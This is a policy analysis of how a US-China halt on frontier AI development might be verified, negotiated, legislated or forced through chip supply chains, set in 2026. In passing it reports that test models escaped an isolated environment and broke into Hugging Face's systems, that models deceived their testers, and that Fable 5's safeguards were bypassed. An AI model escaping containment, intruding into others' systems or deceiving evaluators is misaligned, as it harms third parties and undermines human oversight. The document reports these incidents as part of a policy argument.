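Finke recommends limits that hold for a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing them. Any party could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances. Scher and colleagues would keep the halt until researchers had been solving alignment problems for years and agreed that their methods worked, which could take decades. Finke's version would be easier for a sceptical president to accept because it comes up for review on a known date, but it is also more likely to end too early.

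Finke proposes four months' notice for withdrawal, which is rather short. Only about 28 percent of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study had a shorter notice period. Finke also assumes that no party could switch off another's data centres, so a state that left would mainly harm its own reputation. That might restrain the United States while it wanted others to trust its promises in trade and defence, but a later president who cared less about this could end American participation in a few months.

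### What inspectors could check today

Inspectors could verify compliance with much of the MIRI draft using existing methods. The easiest task is finding the largest data centres, which can be identified by their buildings and electricity use. The table summarises what Scher and colleagues consider possible.

| Task | Possible with existing methods | Still difficult or undeveloped |
|---|---|---|
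| Finding chips | Sites with 100,000 H100-equivalents, and probably those with 10,000 | Sites with 1,000 are uncertain, and below 100 the search may be very hard |
| Following new chips | Monitoring the few factories that make advanced chips and memory | Exact definitions of the hardware to be monitored |
| Telling training from ordinary use | Inspectors on site, cameras, power measurements and slow network cables | Secure mechanisms inside the chip, which need two to five years of development |
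| Checking research | Interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence | Proof that no secret project exists |
| Checking what existing models do | Monitoring of users by AI companies | Reliable detection of models that help to build better ones |

Slow cables work because training requires chips to exchange far more data than answering users' questions does. If inspectors limit the connections between chips, the owner can still run a model but cannot efficiently train a large one. Mechanisms inside the chip would let inspectors check its use remotely. The estimate of two to five years comes from a 2024 study by Aarne and colleagues, and Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress a year later. Retrofitting chips already in use would then take perhaps another one or two years.

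A halt could begin before this technology is ready. Under the draft, owners would have to switch off any chips that inspectors could not monitor adequately, and inspectors can confirm that a machine is off. With poor verification, people would therefore lose the use of more working chips.

The last row of the table is more worrying. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models could not yet do enough research to bring superintelligence much closer, so inspectors could concentrate on training. Models have improved a lot since then. If running a model can advance AI research, inspectors would have to know what the model is doing, and nobody has shown that they could find this out.

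### When a race is a prisoner's dilemma

Even good inspections would not produce an agreement if each government preferred to race. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from the beliefs of those who advocate an American race, which are that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first. They argue that if these beliefs are true, racing is self-defeating. A rival that expected the winner to dominate it would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. If the developers lost control of a system that could defeat any army, their own country would be defenceless too. The few people who controlled such a system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, which would endanger American democracy.

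A simple model shows how a government's estimate of the risk affects its choice. Suppose each government assigns 10 points to building superintelligence first and keeping control of it, 6 to a halt that both sides observe, and 0 to a rival's victory or a loss of control by anyone. If both race, each has an even chance of finishing first. Let p be the probability that the winner loses control. Then racing is worth 10(1 − p) to a government if the other side halts, and 5(1 − p) if both race.

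If both governments put p at 10 percent, the payoffs are as follows, with the American one first:

| | China halts | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States halts** | 6, 6 | 0, 9 |
| **United States races** | 9, 0 | 4.5, 4.5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If China halts, the United States gets 9 by racing and 6 by halting. If China races, the United States gets 4.5 by racing and 0 by halting. Racing is better in both cases, and the same is true for China, so both race and get 4.5 each, when both halting would have given them 6 each.

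Now suppose both governments put p at 50 percent:

| | China halts | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States halts** | 6, 6 | 0, 5 |
| **United States races** | 5, 0 | 2.5, 2.5 |

If China halts, the United States now does better to halt as well, because a mutual halt is worth 6 to it and racing alone is worth 5. If China races, the United States still does better to race. In this situation, called a trust dilemma, both governments want the mutual halt, and neither has a reason to leave it as long as it believes that the other will stay. But if they distrust each other, they can still end up racing. Katzke and Futerman believe that the United States and China are in a trust dilemma. In their own example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state, racing alone is worth 2, a race between both is worth 1, and restraint alone is worth 0.

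With these payoffs, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust dilemma when p passes 40 percent, since 10(1 − 0.4) = 6. That threshold is well above the 10 percent chance of extinction that many experts give. It also depends on how much a government values the halt. If a government is nearly content with the world as it is and values the halt at 9.5, the threshold falls to 5 percent. A president who believes that winning the AI race would bring lasting supremacy will value the halt less and tolerate more risk before giving up.

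An agreement requires both governments to prefer halting to racing if the other halts. If only China has that preference, the United States will race whatever China does, and China's best response is to race too. Persuading China alone would therefore not lead to a halt, unless someone outside the United States changed its incentives.

### Whether China would cheat

The most common objection is that China would sign the agreement and then continue in secret. In a prisoner's dilemma, each country should expect the other to do this. Katzke and Futerman reply that in a trust dilemma, China would gain nothing by cheating on a partner that kept its word. It would cheat mainly out of fear that the United States was cheating, and inspections there could reduce that fear. This reply assumes that Beijing takes the danger seriously, which an American president could not take for granted.

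He could, however, decide how much doubt to accept. If q is the chance that China races in secret, the payoffs in the second table make halting worth 6(1 − q) to the United States and racing worth 5(1 − q) + 2.5q. Halting is better as long as q is below about 29 percent, or below 80 percent if p is 80 percent. The more dangerous a government believes superintelligence to be, the less it needs to trust its rival. A country with a lead needs more assurance, because it has a better chance of winning an open race. If the United States had an 80 percent chance of finishing first, the 29 percent limit would fall to 20 percent.

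Katzke and Futerman give an example that leads to the same conclusion. In their example, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If the United States considers both outcomes equally bad, it will build superintelligence. But if inspections could reduce the chance that China builds it to below 10 percent, the United States would do better to stop.

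How far inspections could reduce q depends largely on how many chips a government could hide. Intelligence agencies could probably find a secret site with 10,000 H100s but might well miss one with 1,000. At the efficiency assumed earlier for Horinger, the larger site would take over nine months to reach 10^26 operations, roughly the scale of the largest runs in 2025, and the smaller site would take almost eight years. But the smaller site could pass the draft's ceiling of 10^24 in about a month. So China could probably hide small violations, but it would run a serious risk of discovery if it tried to overtake the present frontier.

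Smuggled chips make the search harder, because sales records do not show where they are. Epoch AI estimates that at least 290,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, far more than a hidden cluster of 10,000 would need. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that registering chips may not be enough if a government deliberately undermines the search on its own territory. Inspectors would then have to rely on defectors, whistleblowers and spies, who can be effective even against highly secret programmes, as when information from the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union.

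The objection is therefore strongest if a small, hidden cluster could produce a dangerous model. That may not be possible with today's methods, but each improvement in efficiency makes it more likely.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed so far

Neither government has publicly proposed limits like these to the other. In his essay of 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei wrote that a global slowdown would require cooperation with China, but also warned of the "grave danger" of a Chinese lead and asked Washington to keep restricting sales of advanced chips to the country. Two days later, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", as Castillo and Chan (2026) report in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*. The state-run newspaper Global Times described the essay as an attempt to hold China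 back and preserve American dominance, according to Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*.

The slowdown rejected here would have kept China behind, so Beijing might respond differently to an offer of equal limits. Mint, citing Bloomberg, adds that leading figures in China's AI industry have generally not asked for a slowdown, and that the government sees AI as a means to economic growth and global power. But China's internet regulator has issued a revised safety framework that calls for monitoring whether AI could escape human control. This evidence gives some support to David Krueger's view that China is more open to regulation than the United States, but little to the idea that China wants to halt AI development.

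Later in September, Xi Jinping visited Washington, and the two governments agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The Chinese text calls the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and the American text calls it the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", but the commitments in the two texts, both quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical. Neither text mentions a limit on training, chips or research.

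On 10 November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, and to alert each other to serious incidents. He said that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shortly before the next summit, the governments had not said publicly what counts as an incident or who would receive an alert. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American research institute, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

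Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The next day Bessent announced that both presidents wanted humans to take part in any military decision made with AI, and did not want AI to act autonomously in major military operations. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the summit contains this understanding. Neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

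Bessent separated the understanding from the competition to build better models. He said of the competition that "we must stay ahead", and argued that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to continue at the frontier. Frudd (2026) reports in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* that Trump announced "joint guardrails" and said that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations", but also that "whoever wins SI wins". At the summit he had opposed any "globalist regulation" of the technology. His remark about winning describes the prisoner's dilemma, in which the prize goes to whoever finishes first and the risk of losing control hardly matters.

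All of these steps are confidence-building measures that may prevent a misunderstanding, for example if an AI agent from one country broke into a power grid in the other and the victim took it for a deliberate attack. But both governments could honour every commitment they have announced and still train models of any size. The military understanding concerns how armed forces use AI and does not affect what companies build.

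Such measures can come before real limits. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on their hotline in June 1963 and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests that August, although they had been negotiating about tests for years. Scher and colleagues also propose starting with transparency and confidence-building and adding restrictions in stages. In the model, the incident channel does little to lower q because it does not help either side find hidden chips. Exchanging testing methods could matter more. If American and Chinese evaluators tested models the same way and found the same dangerous behaviour, both governments might raise their estimate of p.

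## How the US government could come to support a halt

Anyone who wants to persuade the US government that the risk is greater than it thinks has to begin with Donald Trump, whose term runs until January 2029. Congress can press him and in rare cases overrule him, but most of the ways the country could join a halt require his signature.

### The administration's position in December 2026

Trump's AI policy relies on voluntary measures, such as the process for sharing new models with the government that he set up by executive order on 2 June. A second order on 29 September, which The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announces, made the name change to "Super Intelligence" official but did not affect what companies may build.

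On the same day, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with the president. They promised to set up internal teams to track what their models can do, to work with outside auditors and to appoint an independent committee to supervise the teams, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

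Officials met the companies again on 3 December and agreed on deadlines. The companies must hire their auditors by the end of the month. They must also announce a timetable for technical controls that keep models from entering computer systems "in unexpected ways", according to a White House statement in the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026). Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. The deadlines make the accord easier to check, but a company that met them all could still train a model of any size.

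Trump's own remarks about regulating AI are mixed. At the United Nations in September, he repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026) and promised to "encourage it, not rein it in" (Common Dreams, *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*). In November, after meeting Xi Jinping, he spoke of joint guardrails and moderate regulation. These remarks are compatible if he accepts rules about how people use AI but not rules that would slow its development. His new Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, fits this reading because its job is to coordinate federal work to keep the United States ahead.

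### The legal routes and the votes they need

Trump will face a Democratic-controlled Congress from 3 January 2027. In the November midterm elections, Democrats won 260 of the 435 House seats, with two races still undecided on 4 December (Lee, *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years*, 2026). Republicans will have at least 173 (The Korea Times, *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats*, 2026). In the Senate, Democrats will control 56 seats and Republicans 44 (CBS News, *Peltola wins Alaska 2026 Senate election*, 2026).

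**A treaty** would need 11 Republican votes if all 100 senators voted and every Democrat was in favour. That would be difficult, but New START, a nuclear arms treaty with Russia, passed by 71 to 26 in 2010 with 13 Republican votes. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty failed by 48 to 51 in 1999, three years after Bill Clinton signed it. The Senate can vote on a treaty only if the president negotiates one first.

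**An agreement approved by both houses** needs only a simple majority in each. In practice it would also need the votes of four Republican senators, because senators can hold up most measures by refusing to end debate, and ending debate takes 60 votes. Presidents have used this route mostly for trade, but in 1972 Congress also approved a five-year arms control agreement that froze the number of American and Soviet missile launchers.

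**An agreement by the president alone** needs no votes, so it is quick to conclude and easy to abandon. Barack Obama joined the Paris Agreement on climate change this way in 2016. Trump withdrew, Joe Biden rejoined, and Trump ordered a second withdrawal on the day he returned to office. A 1961 law forbids a president to limit American armaments in a militarily significant way without a treaty or an act of Congress. Lawyers could dispute whether that law covers a commercial language model.

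**A statute** faces the same 60-vote hurdle in the Senate, and then needs either the president's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

**Existing executive powers** need no new vote, but they have to come from the Constitution or a law Congress has already passed. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills because neither gave him the authority. The same limit applies to an agreement a president makes alone. The president can promise China that American companies will stop training frontier models, but needs a statute to make them stop.

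| Route | Votes if everyone is present | Republicans needed if every Democrat agrees | Possible against the president's will? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 67 senators | 11 senators | No |
| Agreement approved by both houses | 218 representatives, 60 senators | 4 senators | No |
| Agreement by the president alone | None | None | No |
| Statute with his signature | 218 representatives, 60 senators | 4 senators | No |
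| Statute over his veto | 290 representatives, 67 senators | 30 representatives, 11 senators | Yes |
| Existing executive powers | None | None | No |

Democrats could abolish the 60-vote rule with a simple majority of the Senate, but they would gain little while Trump could veto the bills they passed.

### What the government did to Anthropic in June 2026

On 12 June, ten days after Trump's order on voluntary testing, his administration imposed a compulsory requirement on Anthropic. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told the company in a letter to apply for an "individually-validated license" before any export, re-export or transfer of its two most capable models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (News Times 2026, quoting Bloomberg's copy). He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if it did not comply, according to the Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted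 to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

The order covered every foreign national, including those who work for Anthropic in the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone, as it explained the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

Lutnick relied on two legal provisions, according to the law firm Mayer Brown in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (Mondaq, 2026). Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets the department notify a particular company by letter that it needs a licence, if there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military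 intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The letter applies only to the company that receives it.

Lutnick named that risk but gave no details of the evidence. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around the safeguards meant to stop Fable 5 from finding weaknesses in software. The company replied that the method had turned up only minor flaws, which other public models could also find.

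The order's legal basis was doubtful for several reasons. Mayer Brown's lawyers point out that the department had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. Customers use these models over the internet, and the department had said in three opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export. A bill then before Congress would have given the department power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought it had none. The order also applied to foreigners from every country, although the regulation concerns only particular countries.

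In a letter of 18 June, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House also questioned whether the department had followed the 2018 act, which requires it to consult other agencies and give public notice before identifying an emerging technology. They asked what Lutnick would need to see before lifting the order, and whether he had judged other developers' models by the same standard. According to The Next Web (2026), a legal technology company that used Fable 5 asked a federal court on 23 June to strike the order down.

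The dispute was brief. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of trusted organisations to use Mythos 5, after Anthropic had promised to work with the government on what his letter called "protocols and standards and releases" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). He reserved the right to change the licence requirements again (Washington Examiner, *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*). Four days later the department lifted the controls on both models (Gokkoyun, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, 2026).

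So the executive branch can take a leading model off the market within hours, without Congress. It could send the same letter to every American developer. But export law governs only what reaches foreigners, so it can't halt what Americans build. A company could keep training a new model if it kept its foreign staff away from it. Most laboratories employ many foreign researchers, so this would slow them but not stop them.

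In the short run, the legal limits may matter less than the companies' willingness to comply. Anthropic negotiated, and its technical staff met officials almost every day. Another developer initially released its newest models only to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to, without ordering it. A president could probably get a pause of a few weeks through letters and telephone calls, but a halt of several years would require a law that survived in court. The administration may also be less ready to act than the Anthropic case suggests, because the two sides had already quarrelled. Earlier in the year, the company had refused to let the armed forces use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist.

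### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The bill from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar (S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House) would give the government the authority over AI training that it now lacks. It would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause other advanced AI.

Sanders and Casar narrowed the definition of superintelligence while they were preparing the bill. Their first summary included any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. By 23 September, the system had to exceed human performance across most domains, or be able to destroy or disempower humanity, according to their press release in the Orlando Advocate, *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Under the earlier wording, a developer might have had to argue in court that a model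 already on sale was worse than people at most things.

The bill also forbids what its sponsors call precursor characteristics, which include a model's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, and modify its own functions. Researchers have already caught models deceiving their testers, so a strict regulator could apply this part of the bill to existing products. Casar told reporters that the bill was also aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more advanced models without human help.

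The pause on advanced development would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was operating and had issued safety rules. The House version generally counts a system as advanced at 10^25 operations or more. After the pause, developers would submit a plan before starting work on a model and would need approval before releasing it. So the pause would be "regulatory" in the sense of the 2023 debate, and whoever ran the new department would decide when it ended. A president who disliked the law could appoint someone to write lenient rules in a few weeks, while one who wanted a long halt could take years to issue them.

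People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", meaning they would have to dissolve permanently, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). The department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence built despite the ban.

The bill would make it American policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence, coordinate with allies and use export controls. The new department would work on this with the State Department. The domestic pause would not depend on any of these efforts and would begin whatever China did. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. Chinese developers could catch up within months, so the bill works best as a way for the United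 States to carry out its side of an agreement, or as a first step that American diplomats could offer to make permanent.

### What the new Congress could pass

Bills lapse if they have not passed by the end of a Congress, so Sanders and Casar will have to introduce theirs again in January. They wanted it to be a top priority for a Democratic majority. The party's plans for its first 100 days focus instead on the cost of living and investigating the administration, although Democrats also argue that the growth of AI demands action, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026).

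Shortly before the election, Trump promised to become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost, but added that "at some point we'll probably make deals", NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026) reports. One of those deals might cover AI. The conservative commentator Bill O'Reilly would be surprised if Trump vetoed a law regulating it, according to International Business Times UK's *Bill O'Reilly Says Trump Is 'Not Scared' of AI* (2026). However, O'Reilly was guessing, and he was not talking about a ban.

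To override a veto, a united Democratic Party would need the votes of about one in six House Republicans and one in four Republican senators. Democrats would probably not be united, since the Sanders bill comes from the party's progressive wing. Each Democrat who voted against it would have to be replaced by another Republican, so if 40 House Democrats opposed a pause, its supporters would need 70 House Republicans instead of 30.

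Congress rarely overrides a presidential veto, but it has done so on foreign policy. In 1986 it imposed sanctions on South Africa over Ronald Reagan's veto, and 31 Republican senators voted to override. In Trump's first term Congress overrode one of his ten vetoes, on the annual defence bill. That bill had passed every year for six decades, and members of both parties had projects in it.

A measure is therefore more likely to succeed inside a bill that the president needs, such as one of the 12 that fund the government each year. The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons this way in 1992. Congress added a nine-month moratorium to a spending bill that also paid for a particle accelerator in Texas. George H. W. Bush opposed the moratorium but signed the bill a month before an election, so ordinary majorities in Congress were enough. It helped that Moscow had already stopped testing,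 and that the US government carried out its own tests, so Congress could refuse to pay for them. AI companies pay for their own training runs, so a similar clause would have to regulate private firms, and Trump would have more reason to let the government shut down than to sign it.

A full pause has little chance of getting through the new Congress over a veto. Compulsory testing, audits and incident reporting have a better chance, because some Republicans already want them. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, and a Democrat wrote the 2025 bill on testing advanced systems, and the ten House members who asked for faster work on AI oversight in September came from both parties. Such a law would give the government inspectors and legal powers that a later halt would need, though it would not limit training.

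Congress can also act without the president's signature. It can hold hearings and demand documents from the companies, and Trump's cabinet nominees will need some Democratic votes. These powers could bring out evidence about the danger, but they cannot stop a training run.

### What might change minds

In the simple model of the race, a government that sees a 10 percent risk of losing control gets 9 points if it races while its rival halts, and 6 from a mutual halt. The model leaves out domestic politics. If racing would lose the president support worth more than 3 points to him, he will prefer the mutual halt even if he is no more afraid of AI than before. He would halt while China raced only if he expected racing to lose him more than 4.5 points. Public pressure could therefore lead a president to negotiate a mutual halt well before it was strong enough to make him halt alone.

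#### Public opinion

The Associated Press and the research centre NORC questioned 2,140 American adults between 24 and 28 September 2026. Sixty-four percent believed that AI was developing too quickly, and about eight in ten considered keeping human control over AI an important priority for the government. Sixty-seven percent disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, and 31 percent approved. A sample of this size has a margin of error of at least two points, so there is little doubt that most American adults held these views.

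It is less clear what the majorities want. Someone who thinks AI is developing too quickly may want a slowdown, a halt or just better rules for schools, and International Business Times UK cautions that the figures do not show which regulations people would support. The figures also do not show how much people care. Voters in the midterms were angry mainly about high prices and corruption, so the Democrats cannot claim a mandate to stop AI.

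Public alarm has changed American policy on dangerous technology before. In the 1950s and early 1960s, radioactive fallout from nuclear tests turned up in milk and in children's teeth. The outcry helped bring about the 1963 treaty against tests in the atmosphere, which the Senate approved by 80 to 19. The treaty still allowed underground tests, so the fallout largely stopped but weapons development continued. A government under pressure over AI might similarly address the harms voters notice, such as fraud or lost jobs, without restricting the training of AI models.

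Public support for a nuclear freeze did not change US policy in the early 1980s. Large majorities told pollsters they favoured a mutual freeze on American and Soviet nuclear weapons, and in 1983 the House passed a resolution in favour of one. Reagan opposed it, the Senate voted it down, and new American missiles arrived in Europe that autumn. Some historians believe the freeze movement made Reagan more willing to negotiate later, though any such effect took several years and a new Soviet leader.

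#### Elections

A newly elected president can change AI policy immediately. Joe Biden issued an order under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, that required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. A successor could reverse Trump's policy just as quickly, and several possible candidates for 2028 published AI plans in the autumn of 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times. But the next president takes office in January 2029, so developers have more than two years before then.

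A midterm defeat has much less effect on a president who is determined to continue. In 2006 voters tired of the Iraq war gave Democrats both houses of Congress. George W. Bush responded by sending more troops. When Congress passed a timetable for withdrawal, he vetoed it, and the House fell far short of the votes needed to override the veto. Trump is in a similar position, since he cannot run again and has described winning the AI race as decisive.

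#### A serious incident

In 1962 the thalidomide disaster turned a stalled drug bill into law within months. Senator Estes Kefauver had been trying to tighten the rules for medicines when the public learned that thalidomide, a sedative, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, most of them in Europe. Both houses then passed his bill unanimously, and manufacturers have since had to prove that a drug works before they may sell it. Kefauver had a draft ready, an agency already existed to enforce it, and nobody could deny the harm.

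The AI incidents of 2026 have not led the US government to support a halt. In July, OpenAI disclosed that models being tested had escaped an isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic and Meta also reported break-ins by their own models. Members of Congress wrote letters and bills, and the White House responded with a voluntary accord. Nobody had died, and the damage was hard for most people to picture.

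A worse incident would probably lead to binding rules of some kind, and Congress could use the Sanders bill as a draft. Whether the rules amounted to a halt would depend on whom Americans blamed. A pause would be an obvious response if a model escaped from a laboratory in California, but the same damage could strengthen the case for racing China if a Chinese model caused it, or seemed to.

#### Requests from industry

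The June order against Anthropic came after another American company warned senior officials that researchers could get around the model's safeguards. Officials acted quickly on the warning. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts then signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions, and it did so about two weeks later, although the talks with Anthropic may have influenced that decision more than the letter did.

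In September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI asked for slower frontier AI development under government oversight. Trump gave them an accord that leaves oversight largely to the companies. Employees at OpenAI and Google DeepMind went further than their employers and endorsed the superintelligence ban, but this had no visible effect on the White House.

Industry has sometimes helped bring about a real prohibition. In 1986 DuPont, the largest maker of the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, announced its support for international limits. A year later the United States signed the Montreal Protocol, which the Senate approved by 83 to 0. DuPont expected to sell substitutes for the products it gave up. An AI company that stopped frontier development would have only its existing models to sell, although its investors have paid for the next ones.

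## Cutting off the supply of AI chips from outside the United States

Other governments could try to halt American AI development without waiting for a new president or a friendlier Congress. Foreign factories make almost all the AI chips in American data centres, and the few American factories depend on foreign machines, chemicals and memory. In a supply-chain pause, the countries that control these supplies would withhold them so that American developers could not build larger models. If they could do this without more harm to themselves than they were willing to accept, premise 3 would be false.

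PauseAI thinks that any one of three companies could cut off the supply of AI chips: Nvidia, which designs most of them; TSMC, which makes them; and ASML, the Dutch company that builds the machines TSMC uses. It wants to lobby all three, along with the governments that have leverage over them. Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, instead wants the supplier countries to bargain with their chips and machines, mainly for access to American AI.

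### How an AI chip reaches an American data centre

An AI chip begins as a design. To make the processor, a factory coats a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, projects a pattern onto it, and etches the pattern into the surface, repeating these steps for dozens of layers. Memory makers stack thin memory chips into blocks, called high-bandwidth memory, which can feed data to the processor as fast as it needs. A packaging plant mounts the processor and memory side by side, and an assembler builds the packaged chips into a server.

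American companies design most AI chips. Nvidia's chips provided a little over 60 percent of the world's AI compute in early 2026, by Epoch AI's estimate, and much of the rest came from chips that Google and Amazon designed for themselves. PauseAI's statement that Nvidia designs virtually all training chips is therefore out of date. Google trains its Gemini models on its own chips and could continue without Nvidia. The US government has legal power over all these companies, so no foreign government can withhold their designs.

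PauseAI's argument is stronger for TSMC, which makes chips for Nvidia, Google and Amazon. Taiwan's government can require licences for exports of strategic goods, and it has tried to use chips as diplomatic pressure at least once. In September 2025 it announced limits on chip exports to South Africa in a dispute over its office there, then suspended the plan within days. An advanced wafer takes three or four months to make, so a halt to new production alone would take months to affect American buyers, but they would notice within weeks if Taiwan also held back finished chips. TSMC knows whose designs it is manufacturing, so Taiwan could block AI chips while still exporting chips for phones and cars.

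ASML is the only company that makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. TSMC, Samsung, Intel and SK Hynix all need them for their most advanced chips, according to Xataka's *EEUU incorpora a Países Bajos a la alianza Pax Silica* (2026). The Dutch government decides whether to license their export. If it refused every licence, chipmakers would keep the machines they have, and a chip shortage would appear a year or more later, when new production lines failed to open.

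A refusal to service the machines would work faster. Without ASML's maintenance, the output of Chinese factories would deteriorate within 12 to 18 months, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), which gives no source for the estimate. The estimate is for older machines, and newer ones may need more maintenance. ASML might even be able to shut some machines down at once. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that the company could disable TSMC's EUV machines remotely, an ability intended as a precaution against a Chinese invasion. But ASML's customers use the same machines to make phone and laptop chips, so the Netherlands could hardly stop the production of AI chips without stopping that of many other chips.

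Japanese companies supply about 90 percent of the light-sensitive chemicals for EUV machines, and Tokyo Electron makes nearly all the equipment that applies them. Japan's trade ministry controls exports of both, and a government-backed fund owns JSR, one of the main chemical makers. The chemicals last only months, so factories cannot stockpile them for years. But when Japan tightened licensing for three chipmaking chemicals sold to South Korea in July 2019, Korean factories never had to stop. Japan kept approving some shipments, and Korean companies found other suppliers.

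The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung made roughly four-fifths of the world's high-bandwidth memory in 2025, and the American company Micron made nearly all the rest, largely in Taiwan and Japan. Most of this memory goes into AI chips, so a South Korean embargo would damage other industries less than a Dutch one.

| Link | Approximate share | Who controls exports | When American buyers would notice |
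|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, just over 60% of AI compute | United States | Within weeks |
| Fabrication | TSMC, almost all leading AI chips | Taiwan | Within weeks |
| EUV machines | ASML, 100% | Netherlands | After a year or more, or sooner without servicing |
| Chemicals for EUV machines | Japanese companies, about 90% | Japan | After some months |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung, about 80% | South Korea | After one to three months |

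The times are rough estimates, because companies do not publish how much stock they hold. They apply only to the supply of new chips. Even if TSMC closed tomorrow, all data centres in the United States would keep running with the chips they already have.

### How far the installed chips would go

Suppose that each year developers use five times as much compute for their largest training runs, and better algorithms make each operation three times as useful. Next year's largest run is then worth 5 × 3 = 15 of this year's. If chip deliveries stop and the runs can no longer get bigger, better algorithms still make next year's largest run worth three of this year's.

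Because these gains multiply, the simplest comparison is how long a given improvement takes. A hundredfold gain takes ln 100 / ln 15 = 1.7 years before the embargo and ln 100 / ln 3 = 4.2 years after it. Development would continue at roughly 40 percent of its former pace.

Both rates are close to published estimates. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Early in 2026 it estimated that the world's stock of AI compute was growing about 3.3-fold a year. The second figure is a better guide to the long run, because training compute cannot grow faster than the stock of chips indefinitely. The rate of algorithmic progress is much less certain. Epoch AI's 2024 study of language models found a range equivalent to gains of about two to five times a year.

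| Yearly growth in compute | Yearly gain from algorithms | Months for a hundredfold gain, with deliveries | Months without deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 20 | 50 |
| 3.3 | 3 | 24 | 50 |
| 5 | 2 | 24 | 80 |
| 5 | 5 | 17 | 34 |

The last column assumes that algorithms would improve as quickly as before. A chip shortage would probably slow that improvement, because researchers test new methods on the same chips. But it would also give them a stronger reason to look for methods that need less computing power, and AI systems that do research could speed up the search.

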